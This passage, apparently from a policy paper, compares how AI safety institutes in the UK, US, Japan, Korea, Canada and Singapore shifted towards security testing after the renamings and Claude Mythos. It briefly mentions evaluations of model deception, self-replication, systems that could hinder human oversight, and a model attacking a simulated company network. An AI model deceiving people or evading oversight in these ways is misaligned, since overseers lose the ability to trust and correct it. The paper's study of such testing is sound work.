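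The institutes' names made little difference to their hacking tests. A "safety" institute in Tokyo and a "standards and innovation" centre in Washington were running the same hacking test on the same Chinese model. The UK institute had also worked with the American centre on a 41-task hacking test of Kimi K3.

Japanese politicians responded to the same threat. Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the search for software flaws after the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos "a race against time". A month later the government drafted a revision of its AI plan with Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. A policy proposal on the Japan AI Safety Institute's website called for more cyber specialists and stronger cyber evaluation, but not a new name. The government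 had already planned in December 2025, before Mythos appeared, to double the institute's staff.

### Security work in South Korea, Canada and Singapore

South Korea's institute moved in the same direction, though less detail is available about its tests. When it opened in November 2024, its subjects included misuse and loss of control (The Korea Times, 2024). In October 2025 its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said that institutes worldwide were shifting from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) also reported that the Korean institute expected much more money in 2026. One of the institute's sections handles AI risks to national security alongside policy and international work.

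Other Korean bodies do some of the security work. In July, the science ministry and the internet security agency published a guide to testing AI systems by attacking them, and the institute is not a named author (Digital Policy Alert, *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency*, 2026).

Canada went further in this direction. In June 2026 Anthropic gave the country's existing cyber security centre access to Mythos (Reevely and Osman, 2026, *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*). The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute still describes a wider task that covers fraud, impersonation and systems that might hinder human oversight. Its research programme awarded $2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). In March 2026 CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the programme,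 announced over $1 million more for research on how AI and society affect each other (CIFAR, 2026). A country with a capable cyber agency can evidently meet the new demand without converting its safety institute.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute has concentrated on leaks of private data. With the Korean institute, it tested whether AI agents could do routine office work without revealing sensitive information. It also brought together participants from 14 countries to look for leaks in English and regional languages, and reported weaker protection outside English. This work concerns both security and whether AI serves speakers of different languages equally well.

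Rising cyber abilities therefore explain much of the growth in misuse testing, and neither theory deserves much credit for predicting it. The rise in those abilities cannot explain the 2025 renamings, which came about 14 months (UK) and ten months (US) before Mythos completed an attack on a simulated company network. It also does not explain why bias was dropped, because Japan and Canada have strengthened their cyber defences too, yet Japan still includes social impact in its institute's scope and Canada still pays for research on it. Bias disappeared from the mandate in the two countries where political leaders objected to it, which is fairly good evidence for political control. Scope statements are only official wording, though, and the Japanese institute may do less on social impact than its overview implies.

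### Published studies of the renamings

No published study appears to have tested either family of theories on these two bodies, so the scores above are new and no one else has checked them. Several researchers have discussed the renamings for other purposes.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) comes closest to assessing the UK institute as an organisation. It rates several systems of AI governance on six criteria taken from political theory. The institute does best on the division of work between levels of government and on accountability, where it is "adequate" because it publishes reports and software. It is "strained" on legitimacy, resilience, and the ability of affected people to contest decisions. It is "failing" on the power to correct mistakes, because it cannot compel a developer to disclose or change anything.

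The paper attributes the institute's change of scope to political rather than technical decisions and notes that no law protects it. This is consistent with the theory of political control, but the paper was not designed to test that theory and does not consider what staff wanted. Its claim that the US had withdrawn from joint testing is also out of date, because the two bodies published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 three months after the paper appeared.

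*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI policy in the US, the EU and China, uses theory more directly. It combines securitisation theory, which examines how leaders present an issue as a threat that justifies special measures, with the study of the habits and rules that shape each government's practice. It finds that governments talk about AI threats in similar ways but act differently because each relies on its own institutions. The study does not cover Britain, but the pattern fits the UK and the US well. Both governments stressed national security in 2025, and the British body then expanded its alignment research while the American one studied Chinese competitors.

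Other papers treat the renamings as evidence of a wider change in language. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI by its behaviour, says that each shift "has an independent cause" but that together they moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. This describes official wording fairly but fits the institute's work less well, since British testing of unreleased models for dangerous abilities increased. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of how AI executives talk, attributes the turn from safety towards action to a combination of technological, commercial and political forces, an explanation broad enough to fit almost any outcome.

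Sources disagree even on whether the British mandate grew or shrank. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a policy database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, says the new name reflected a broader mandate covering both safety and security. Most critics in 2025 said the mandate had narrowed. Both views have some support, because the mandate added fraud and child sexual abuse but lost bias.

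Language also makes comparisons abroad harder. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The British change from "safety" to "security", which caused much argument in English, is therefore hard to express in Chinese.

### How much two cases can show

The sixteen rows are not independent of one another, so statistical tests on this sample would be meaningless. A government that values security will affect misuse testing, safeguards and publication together, and a body that loses staff will do less of everything. The two countries also influenced each other. They tested models together, dealt with the same developers and watched the same American election.

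The forecasts are also reconstructions, so hindsight may have influenced the emphasis given to each theory and the predictions drawn from it. Halperin's account of organisational essence, for instance, could have supported a forecast of open resistance or mass resignations, and neither happened. A fairer test would be to give the 2024 documents to people who knew nothing of the renamings and ask them to apply the theories.

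Secrecy hides more of the US centre's work than the UK institute's. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the public has seen only a handful. If the hidden tests included deception and self-replication, the centre's loss-of-control work may have grown, and both theories' predictions about it would be wrong. The UK institute publishes far more, but its work on biological weapons and with the Home Office is mostly not public, so a function can look narrower because it has become more sensitive.

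Names and headings can also make continuing work look new or discontinued. British researchers now study persuasion as "human influence", and American officials describe loss of control as an "SI control incident". Someone searching for the 2023 terms would conclude that both subjects had disappeared. The outcomes here are based on tests, money, agreements and staff where these are public. For American societal-impact work and British work on bias, they also depend partly on the absence of visible output, so a single unpublished project could change either row.
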